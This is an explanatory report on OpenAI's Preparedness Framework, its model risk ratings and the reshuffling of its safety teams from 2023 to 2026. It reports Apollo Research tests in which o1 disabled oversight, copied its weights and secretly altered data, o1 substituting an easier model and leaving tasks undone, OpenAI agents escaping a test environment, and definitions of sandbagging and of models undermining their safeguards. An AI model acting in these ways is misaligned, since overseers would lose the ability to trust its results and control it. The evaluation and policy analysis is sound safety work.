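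The condition applied only at the critical level, so it didn't cover a model rated high for cybersecurity that began breaking into well-defended systems unprompted. Stein-Perlman, who found the sentence frustrating in 2025, was milder in December 2023. He called the focus on misuse reasonable for the time being, but thought that once models could cause a catastrophe by scheming, developers should have good evidence that their controls would stop the models.

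### The scorecard for o1

OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason at length before answering. In o1's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, OpenAI (2024) rated it medium for CBRN and persuasion and low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. The Preparedness team had chosen test results as indicators of each level. When a model reached or approached an indicator, the Safety Advisory Group examined the evidence before settling on a rating.

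For cybersecurity, the team used more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had hacking tools and 12 attempts at each challenge. It solved 46% of the high school-level challenges but only 13% of those at both college and professional level. OpenAI found that o1 often began with a sensible plan but carried it out poorly or failed to change course. OpenAI concluded that the model did not improve real attackers' abilities enough to be rated medium risk.

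The CBRN results were more mixed. OpenAI had 46 biology experts compare the model's answers to questions about making biological threats with answers by other experts. The version without safety training won 75% of comparisons for accuracy and 80% for how easy the procedure would be to carry out in a laboratory. On a test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures, o1 did worse than the median scientist with a PhD. Outside specialists tried 34 scenarios involving new chemical or biological weapons and rated 22 medium, 12 low and none high, because the model was good at summarizing published research but gave little extra help in designing a new weapon that would work.

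OpenAI rated o1 medium because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It ruled out high because it judged that novices would still lack hands-on laboratory skills. This is plausible, but none of the tests OpenAI listed had novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help, so the category's most important boundary, between medium and high, rested on expert judgment rather than direct measurement.

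The nuclear and radiological tests show how mitigations could change a rating. Nine specialists held 42 conversations with the version without safety training. Reviewers downgraded four conversations initially rated high, and the final ratings were 32 low and 10 medium. The protected version refused all the prompts that had led to medium or high ratings, and OpenAI rated it low for this part of the category. OpenAI used no classified information and acknowledged that this limited what it could assess.

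For Model Autonomy, the team tested whether o1 could do software work, compete in machine learning contests and complete tasks relevant to acquiring resources. The model resolved 40.9% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. It failed the main resource tasks, such as setting up a server to run another AI model. An automated grader sometimes passed its attempts, but human reviewers found that o1 had left major parts undone, in several cases by substituting an easier model for the required one.

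o1's low rating for Model Autonomy was debatable. One of the two ways to reach medium required only completing well-specified coding tasks on a small or artificial codebase, and o1 was fixing two in five problems from real codebases. OpenAI instead based the rating on the dangers the category was meant to track, and found that o1's ability to escape, improve itself or acquire resources had not advanced enough for a medium rating.

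The overall rating was medium, the highest rating in any category. The Safety Advisory Group gave the protected version the same overall rating as the unprotected one "to err on the side of caution". In practice, this caution did not restrict OpenAI, because a medium model could still be released and neither the security rule nor the limit on development applied to it. OpenAI did add protections, including removing sensitive CBRN material from the training data, refusing some requests for political persuasion and suspending users who misused the model. It described them as preparation for models that would reach a high rating.

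OpenAI also warned that its results were a lower bound on what o1 could do, since better prompts, further training or different software around the model might reveal more. A lower bound can show that a model has reached a threshold, but it is weaker evidence that the model has not. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, had this problem with an earlier version of o1, estimating that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, for instance because the model had used the tools incorrectly.

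The same system card reports evidence about propensity, separately from the Preparedness evaluations. Apollo Research gave o1 a goal, told it to pursue that goal strongly, and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. The model tried to disable what it took to be its oversight in 5% of cases and to copy its weights elsewhere in 2%. In a data-processing task, it secretly altered the data to suit its own goal in 19% of cases, and in 6% when Apollo left out the instruction to pursue the goal strongly. Apollo had designed the scenarios to provoke such behavior, so these rates don't predict how often it would happen in ordinary use. Apollo also thought o1 probably wasn't capable enough as an agent for this to end in catastrophe. OpenAI still rated o1 low for Model Autonomy, which was consistent with the framework because its definitions depended on whether a model could escape,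 not on whether it tried.

### The first medium for Model Autonomy

On 31 January 2025 OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model and the first to be rated medium for Model Autonomy. OpenAI (2025) attributed the higher rating to its performance on SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 61% when it could use OpenAI's internal tools for editing and debugging files. Without them, the launch version scored 39%, below the 48% that OpenAI now reported for o1. The 61% score therefore depended on the tools as well as the model, and OpenAI had not tested o1 with them.

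OpenAI ruled out a high rating because o3-mini did badly on tests of real machine learning research. In one, the model had to reproduce changes that OpenAI employees had made to the company's code, and it succeeded 0% of the time. OpenAI suspected that the model failed partly because it was confused about the format for using tools, as it kept calling one that didn't exist. The score is therefore weak evidence about its research ability.

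The model also still couldn't consistently complete the tasks on acquiring resources. It was rated medium because of its coding, and readers couldn't tell from the rating alone whether OpenAI was worried about a better programmer or a model closer to running itself. OpenAI responded partly by starting to work out how a later model might escape or improve itself. It stopped using the 2023 ratings that April, when the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* became the first under the revised framework.

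### Who made the decisions

The Preparedness team ran the tests and sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership and the board. The advisory group assessed the evidence and recommended what to do, and its chair had the final word within the group. The chief executive, or someone he designated, then made the decision, which the board could reverse. OpenAI's leadership appointed the advisory group's members and chair in consultation with the board, and membership rotated every year.

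OpenAI illustrated the process with a hypothetical emergency. The Preparedness team finds a better way to prompt its models, forecasts that one still in training will reach the critical risk level for cybersecurity within six months, and asks for an urgent review. The advisory group and the chief executive agree with the forecast, so training cannot continue until OpenAI has mitigations to keep the model at high or below and has strengthened its security. The chief executive approves the advisory group's plan, and the board lets the decision stand.

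OpenAI wrote that leadership could act without the advisory group, which had no ability to "filibuster". *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article published after the company's leadership crisis of November 2023, described a hierarchy with the board at the top. But leadership could release a model without the board's prior approval, so the board had to intervene if it disagreed, relying mostly on information from the people whose decision it was reviewing.

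OpenAI promised that qualified third parties would audit its evaluations by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. These audits would follow a schedule set by the advisory group or take place when leadership or the board requested them. Stein-Perlman wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had ignored this commitment and its promise to test models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. The o1 system card does list custom training among the methods OpenAI used, but doesn't identify which results came from that training.

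### An early welcome and a quick retraction

Stein-Perlman had at first been pleased with the framework, calling its publication "a good day for AI safety" in his December 2023 post. He approved of testing for dangerous capabilities, deciding in advance how to respond to the results, and making the commitments public. He also thought it rare for an AI company to promise its board specific information and the power to overrule management.

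A day later he added a note retracting most of the praise. He now thought the thresholds for "high" and "critical" were far too high, and that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching "critical" in any category. He wrote that this, if true, was a fatal flaw. He invited counterarguments and still preferred the framework to having none.

The wording of the cybersecurity threshold partly supports his objection. One criterion for a critical rating is that a model can find and exploit flaws of every severity in all software projects, so a model that could break into most of the world's important systems might not meet it. The other criterion, carrying out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a goal, would probably cover many such models. A model could also be rated critical in another category, for example if it could replicate and survive on its own.

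The objection matters more for a model kept inside the company than for release. OpenAI could not release a model rated high, but it could continue developing the model and let employees use it without having to provide evidence that the model was aligned.

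## Why was the superalignment team dissolved, and where did its work go?

OpenAI closed the superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into a four-year plan. Its two leaders had just left, and one of them wrote that the company had come to put its products ahead of safety. Within days, Fortune reported that the team had always received far less computing power than OpenAI had publicly promised. The remaining researchers moved to other groups, and over the next two years OpenAI opened, closed and merged several more safety teams.

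### The departures

Sutskever announced his departure first, in mid-May, and sounded friendly. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024).

Leike was much more critical. On Friday 17 May he wrote on X that he and OpenAI's leaders had long disagreed about the company's priorities and had reached "a breaking point". He said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and was finding it harder and harder to do its research. He thought OpenAI was long overdue to take the implications of AGI seriously, but he told the staff he believed they could change the company's culture.

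Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that about 25 people remained and that the company told them it was reassigning them. Sutskever later founded a startup called Safe Superintelligence, and Leike joined Anthropic, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (digidai, 2026), an account on a personal website.

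Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, answered Leike on X. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They called for rigorous testing, strong security and a tight feedback loop, and argued that empirical understanding could help OpenAI decide how to proceed. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make more powerful future models safe. This contrast is a little unfair to the superalignment team, whose main results came from experiments on existing models. But the team designed those experiments to learn about future systems, while Altman and Brockman tied safety work to each new model.

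The team had been in a weak position since November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part, and Altman got his job back. Sutskever left the board and, by Kahn's account, never returned to work. According to some reports, he led the team remotely, but people familiar with its work told Kahn that he had no access to that work and did not direct it after Thanksgiving. If they are right, the team had only one of its two leaders for its last six months.

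Altman's firing doesn't seem to have begun as a dispute about superalignment. Natasha McCauley, a board member who voted for it, described the board's reasons in a video deposition played in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she listed resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns that senior leaders had raised about Altman. The superalignment team still lost its most influential advocate as a result of the episode. Kahn's sources said that nobody else on the team had enough standing in the company to win arguments over computing power.

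Kahn counted at least six more safety researchers, from several teams, who left in the months before the closure. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. By August, nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

### The promised fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI had committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the superalignment effort. "To date" limited the promise to a fifth of the hardware OpenAI had or had ordered by then. As the company bought more chips, that amount would have become a smaller share of its total compute, even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full.

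The schedule was much less clear. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year at first and most of the computing power in the fourth year.

Suppose the hardware secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. If the team was to have 20% every year, it would receive 20 units a year, or 80 over four years. At 5% a year, it would receive 20 units in total. If OpenAI delivered most of those 20 units at the end, the team might get only 1 or 2 a year for three years and then 14 to 17 in the last. A team that had received one unit by May 2024 would be far behind under the most generous interpretation and roughly on schedule under the least generous.

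Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never gave it close to 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Their account doesn't show whether OpenAI was behind schedule, because the company could have planned to provide most of that computing power in the final year of its commitment.

The team wanted more computing power than it got, according to Kahn's sources. Its compute came out of the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but the sources said that leadership routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious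 ideas. Days earlier, a member of the team had told the press that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, according to a summary in the news digest OODA Loop. That person may also have been one of Kahn's sources.

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions. OpenAI could have argued that the promise allowed a slow start, or that alignment work on other teams counted toward it. Leike had said in 2023 that the company had set the computing power aside for the problem rather than for his team alone.

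All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, which makes their motives hard to judge. They said they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time included a clause that let it take back the vested equity of former employees who criticized it. Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Leike's complaint about computing power is more credible because he made it under his own name.

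Five sources said the team's access to computing power got worse after the fight over Altman's job, while another said the team had been short of it from the beginning. If that source is right, Sutskever's fall from favor worsened the shortage but can't have caused it.

The Musk trial did little to settle the matter. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, described how OpenAI had closed its safety teams, but The Mendocino Voice's report of her testimony includes nothing about the 20%. On cross-examination, she agreed that commercial AI products need a lot of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

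### Later safety teams

Campbell had worked on a separate team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. It was particularly concerned that a few companies might come to control most of the world's AI capability. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024. Campbell testified that she heard at the end of that year that both AGI Readiness and the superalignment team would be disbanded. Her date for superalignment conflicts with the reports from May, which are more reliable because journalists wrote them at the time. OpenAI offered the staff a chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, and she left.

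OpenAI created a team called Mission Alignment a month before closing AGI Readiness. Altman announced it on 25 September 2024, according to *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The team's job differed from superalignment's, despite the similar name. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026) reports that its six members were meant to turn safety principles into daily practice, and that OpenAI dissolved the team in February 2026 after 16 months. The site is a weak source because it is anonymous, but its dates fit Altman's announcement.

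Neither team took over the technical research, which continued elsewhere in the company. The papers on CriticGPT and sparse autoencoders came out in June 2024, and Johannes Heidecke became head of safety systems that year. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that his work covered both model alignment and the Preparedness evaluations. OpenAI had described these in 2023 as jobs for different teams. Putting them under one manager made it less likely that each group would leave a misaligned frontier model to the other. It may also have made long-term research compete for attention with safety work on the next release.

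OpenAI reorganized again in July 2026. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

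### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff on existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. The company described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but Constantin thought that no single team now had an overall view.

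OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

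Both accounts describe specialists leading the work on each kind of danger, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. Public statements can't settle this, because the specialists could share a manager either way. It would help to know whether anyone below Jain still compares results across the fields, as the original team did when it prepared its monthly report. The three areas OpenAI named are the ones its 2025 framework tracks, and misalignment is not among them. That doesn't mean nobody was responsible for misalignment, since alignment researchers worked elsewhere in the company.

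Relations between OpenAI and its safety staff remained tense. In October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, published a letter they had sent to its leadership, in which they argued that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

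### The statement of March 2025

OpenAI kept some of the ideas behind the superalignment program after the team was dissolved. In March 2025, its *How we think about safety and alignment* divided AI failures by cause into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. Misuse is when people use AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values, such as for phishing, censorship or surveillance. A misaligned AI acts against relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. For example, it might pressure people into doing things they otherwise wouldn't, or undermine their control over it. Societal disruption covers the effects of rapid change, such as growing inequality, or authoritarian governments pulling ahead of democracies because they make better use of AGI.

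OpenAI's 2025 definition of misalignment applies to AI at any level of ability, from an assistant that causes damage while doing a small task for its user to a far more powerful system that resists human control. The definition therefore includes misaligned frontier models, which the 2023 division of work had not covered, but OpenAI didn't assign the work on them to any team.

OpenAI also said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, so the only way to practice was to treat weaker systems with more caution than they seemed to need. This was why it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. By 2025 it saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers able to learn from each how to make the next one safe. It concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Altman and Brockman had made a similar argument in their reply to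 Leike.

Much of the superalignment approach remained in this document. OpenAI still wanted AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, and cited its work on AI-written critiques. It reported using o1's reasoning to improve the model's own alignment, and was looking for ways to turn extra computing power directly into better alignment. It still believed that greater intelligence could help align superintelligence, but conceded that this was "not yet proven".

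In its later statement of principles, OpenAI dropped the commitments that would have let outsiders judge the program's progress. It set no deadline, reserved no share of its computing power and no longer mentioned an automated alignment researcher. It also left out two of the 2023 methods for checking whether alignment had worked: looking for misalignment inside a model, and deliberately training misaligned models to test the other techniques. The omission doesn't show that OpenAI had stopped working on them. The company did plan to study behavior such as deception in secure settings.

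OpenAI relied on what it called defense in depth, in which several safeguards would all have to fail before an accident could happen. This works best when the safeguards fail for different reasons. A model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test could get through both its safety training and its prerelease evaluations this way, so the two layers would protect little better than one.

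Critics objected to OpenAI's wider outlook. MIRI, a nonprofit research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, pointed out in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that OpenAI no longer named extinction explicitly, as it had in some earlier writing, and referred instead to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". MIRI argued that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, criticized OpenAI in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* for treating AI as a mere tool. He thought this view was fine for now but "Obvious Nonsense" in the long term.

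OpenAI had anticipated some of this. It warned against assuming that current training methods produce aligned models by default, and accepted that lessons from earlier models might not hold for later ones. If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, OpenAI might test it only in controlled settings, limit it to trusted users, or release technologies the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Leike's plan had also depended on learning from each model how to align the next. The critics' objection therefore applies to some extent to both approaches, because learning by trial works only if the early failures are small enough to recover from.

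For hard tradeoffs between capability and risk, OpenAI referred readers to the Preparedness Framework, which in March 2025 still sorted dangers by domain.

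## What did the 2025 revision change in the list of categories?

In the version of 15 April 2025, OpenAI still sorted risks by domain, but it tracked three areas instead of four and for the first time set written criteria for choosing them. It put five more areas on a separate list for research. OpenAI explained in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its models had so far been safe to release in the tracked areas because they weren't capable enough to cause severe harm even without safeguards. It expected that to change soon.

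### Severe harm and the five criteria

Under the 2025 framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 definition of catastrophic risk had the same dollar figure but didn't specify a number of deaths. OpenAI set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and left smaller harms, such as an attack that killed 200 people, to its other safety work.

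OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the capability must meet all five criteria.

A risk is plausible if someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm. For example, a chatbot could guide a biology student through making a deadly pathogen. A general feeling that AI will end badly is not enough. A risk is measurable if testers can build evaluations that closely track the danger. Virologists can grade a model's advice on failed experiments, but it would be hard to test whether a model makes a war between two countries more likely. Severe has the meaning given above, so helping thieves empty a few thousand bank accounts would not qualify.

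A risk is net new if nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, using tools like those available in 2021. The comparison includes the attack's scale, its cost and who carries it out, so an old kind of attack can still count. For example, government hackers could already break into power companies in 2021, but a model that let one amateur break into fifty of them in a weekend would create a net new risk.

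A harm is instantaneous if people feel it immediately, and irremediable if nobody can feasibly stop it once it has begun. An easily transmitted pathogen would meet this criterion even if most deaths came months after its release. Unemployment that builds over ten years would probably not, however much damage it did, because governments would have time to respond.

OpenAI based the criteria partly on Meta's safety framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the purpose of the last criterion, since a company can reasonably leave out a harm that people can deal with after it starts. His larger objection was that OpenAI would prepare only for dangers that somebody had already named and measured. He called defending only against threats one can describe in detail "doomed", especially with autonomous models.

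OpenAI's 2023 framework included a workstream on "unknown unknowns" to look for dangers missing from the list. OpenAI dropped it in 2025 and relied on periodic reviews of the list instead. Mowshowitz objected that revising the list once a danger is known defeats the purpose of preparing for unknown ones. Stein-Perlman welcomed the workstream's removal, writing on ailabwatch that it had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. OpenAI's published ratings for o1 covered only the four named categories, which supports his claim that OpenAI had ignored the workstream.

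### Where each category went

OpenAI split two of the 2023 categories, kept one and removed one:

| 2023 category | Place in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked Category: Cybersecurity |
| CBRN, biological and chemical part | Tracked Category: Biological and Chemical |
| CBRN, nuclear and radiological part | Research Category: Nuclear and Radiological |
| Model Autonomy, AI research and self-improvement | Tracked Category: AI Self-improvement |
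| Model Autonomy, long chains of actions | Research Category: Long-range Autonomy |
| Model Autonomy, replication and survival | Research Category: Autonomous Replication and Adaptation |
| Persuasion | None; OpenAI handles it through rules for model behavior, limits on political use and investigations of misuse |
| Unknown unknowns (a workstream) | None; OpenAI reviews the list periodically |
| No 2023 category | Research Category: Sandbagging |
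| No 2023 category | Research Category: Undermining Safeguards |

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it judged that persuasion's risks didn't fit the criteria. Deception, which OpenAI had tested under persuasion in 2023, remains in the 2025 text as an example of how a model might undermine its safeguards.

OpenAI also removed the threshold for self-exfiltration, a model's ability to copy out its own weights. In 2023, that ability had been enough for a Critical rating. Mowshowitz thought self-exfiltration still counted under cybersecurity, and OpenAI does list attacks on its own infrastructure among the dangers of a Critical cyber model. But a model might also copy out its weights without advanced hacking, for example by using a password an employee had left in a file, and the cybersecurity thresholds would not clearly cover that.

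OpenAI has since used a different list for legal purposes. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new document has risk tiers for cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework does. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the bar is more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

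### The High and Critical thresholds

A model reaches High if its capabilities significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. It reaches Critical if its capabilities create a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model and during the development of a Critical one.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
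| Biological and Chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes the obstacles to attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a goal alone |
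| AI Self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

The 2025 revision made the biological and chemical thresholds clearer, and Mowshowitz thought it strengthened them, but it also removed two of the old ways to reach them. In 2023, helping an expert develop even a weak new threat was enough for high, and enabling anyone to create a known threat was enough for critical. In 2025, only a highly dangerous new threat counts, and help with known threats reaches High at most unless the model can do all the work itself. Stein-Perlman noted that the High definition doesn't specify whether the model must enable nearly all novices or one in ten thousand.

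OpenAI made the Critical cyber threshold easier to reach. The 2023 version referred to flaws "across all software projects", while the 2025 version requires only "many hardened real-world critical systems". Mowshowitz considered the cyber thresholds essentially unchanged, and Stein-Perlman still thought Critical was extremely high, but the new wording later affected a rating. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its first Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, for a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework again.

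Stein-Perlman also worried that the High threshold for cybersecurity emphasized automation, since a model might make human hackers far more productive well before it could work without them. The 2023 framework had rated such a model medium. The 2025 definition might still cover a large enough increase in productivity, since automation is only one way to remove an obstacle, but it does not specify how much faster the hackers would have to become.

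For self-improvement, OpenAI defines the Critical threshold by how quickly one generation of models follows another. Its example is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at five times the 2024 pace, instead of about 20 weeks. Twelve weeks at the faster pace would produce three generations, or 60 weeks of progress at the 2024 rate. Mowshowitz estimated at least four generations, since each new model would speed up work on the next. He argued that by the time OpenAI had confirmed that it had reached the threshold, it would be far too late to respond.

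OpenAI calls this measure a lagging indicator and uses the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher as the leading one. In 2023, a model needed only to do AI research fully autonomously to count as critical, for example by finding a way to double the efficiency of computing power. A model that worked alone but no better than a good human scientist would have met that definition, yet it might not meet the new one until the pace of progress had increased fivefold.

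Mowshowitz found the High threshold for self-improvement alarming enough, but he questioned its baseline. He thought OpenAI's models would already have been very close to High in April 2025 if the company had compared them with the tools of 2021, as it does for biology. By using 2024 as the baseline, OpenAI left out the help its researchers were already getting from AI. Stein-Perlman was satisfied with the threshold and didn't think models below it were frightening in this area.

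### The end of low and medium

OpenAI removed the two lowest levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its Preparedness work. None of its main restrictions began at medium, so OpenAI could drop the label without changing which models it restricted.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described a larger change, reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. This is partly a change in what "high" describes. In 2023 OpenAI applied the release rule to the score after mitigation, but the 2025 rating describes the model's capability, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately. Mowshowitz called the new wording a large retreat from OpenAI's commitments but conceded that it wasn't a functional change.

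He still regretted the loss of the lower levels because they let outsiders compare models and see danger increasing. Under the new system, for example, OpenAI would not have reported o3-mini's rise from low to medium in Model Autonomy. OpenAI had argued in 2023 that tracking degrees of risk would help it get ahead of growing threats. It continued to publish test results, so an expert could still follow the trend, but readers no longer had a simple rating.

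### The five Research Categories

A Research Category is an area that could contribute to severe harm but doesn't meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI promises to develop threat models for these areas, improve how it measures them, and publish summaries of its findings "where feasible". The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether the evidence justifies changing the company's practices or the framework. None of the five Research Categories has a High or Critical threshold. Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI's promise to publish capability results with major releases covers only the Tracked Categories.

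Long-range Autonomy is a model's ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, including deceiving people when the plan requires it. If a model has this ability and also rates High in a Tracked Category, OpenAI may require a separate report on safeguards against misalignment.

Autonomous Replication and Adaptation is a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm. The definition applies whether the model is following instructions or acting on its own initiative. It excludes cases where the model also uses capabilities from the Tracked Categories. OpenAI plans to make this a Tracked Category, but it gives no date for the change and no test result that would trigger it.

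The Nuclear and Radiological category covers meaningful help in creating a radiological threat, and help that makes a nuclear threat possible or much faster to develop without detection. OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards for this category in consultation with the US government.

A model is sandbagging when it responds to a test so differently from how it acts in real use that the test is no longer valid. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, describes this as intentionally underperforming. The full definition also covers a model that behaves safely in a safety test but not with its users. If a model did this, OpenAI would look for a way of testing that avoids the problem, or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

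Undermining Safeguards covers a model's actions against its own safeguards, such as deceiving its overseers, colluding with an AI system that monitors it, or planting weaknesses in safety code. If OpenAI finds this in a model rated High in a Tracked Category, the model's safeguards must withstand it.

OpenAI defines both Sandbagging and Undermining Safeguards by "ability and propensity", so its list now covers how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. Suppose two models can both recognize a hacking test and fail it on purpose, but only one does. OpenAI would underestimate how well that model can hack. To know whether to trust a cybersecurity score, testers therefore have to study how the model tends to behave.

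OpenAI continued to call all five "areas of capability" and gave two reasons for putting an area on the research list. Some areas need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked dangers. Sandbagging fits the second description, since failing a test doesn't hurt anyone by itself. Better measurement alone would therefore not make it a Tracked Category, even if sandbagging made every other rating unreliable. Stein-Perlman liked the addition of the research list, but he worried that models would undermine their safeguards in ways that were hard to notice and thought OpenAI didn't really have a plan for this.

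### Did OpenAI apply the criteria evenly?

OpenAI explained its decisions in a few paragraphs but didn't publish an assessment of each capability against each criterion, so readers have to infer which criteria were decisive.

The 2025 revision separated self-improvement from the rest of Model Autonomy because self-improvement poses a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk" and needs different tests. AI capabilities could grow too quickly for OpenAI to track, and its existing oversight might then miss new risks, including a loss of human control over the system. Testers can measure how well a model does research engineering, and the risk is new because no tool available in 2021 could automate AI research. But OpenAI describes the consequences only as "hard-to-predict" and severely harmful, and doesn't explain how a sudden acceleration would lead to thousands of deaths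 or a comparable economic loss.

Nuclear weapons easily meet the severity criterion, but OpenAI moved them to the research list for practical reasons. Much of the necessary information is classified, and OpenAI can't fully study weapons development outside a classified setting, so the risk is hard to measure. A builder would also need fissile material and specialized equipment, which makes it less plausible that a chatbot's help would be decisive. Mowshowitz accepted the move because he considered biological weapons by far the biggest of the CBRN threats.

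These reasons fit radiological weapons less well. These weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so a builder doesn't need a working bomb design. OpenAI calls them a "related but distinct" risk and gives priority to nuclear research because nuclear weapons would likely do much more harm. Yet it still tracks chemical threats, which it considers potentially less severe than biological ones, and uses biological tests to rate the whole category. OpenAI may have had good grounds for treating chemical and radiological weapons differently, since it noted in 2023 that materials are less of an obstacle for biological and chemical weapons. But OpenAI doesn't explain in the 2025 text which criterion radiological weapons fail.

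The decision not to track autonomous replication is the hardest to defend. OpenAI wrote that the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were not mature enough for tracking, although both might qualify later. Replication was measurable to some extent, since outside researchers had tested GPT-4 for it in 2023. Mowshowitz cited RepliBench, a new benchmark whose results he took to show that models were close to replicating autonomously. The risk from replication was also net new. OpenAI had warned in 2023 that a model able to replicate and survive would be very difficult to control, which suggests that the harm could be hard to undo.

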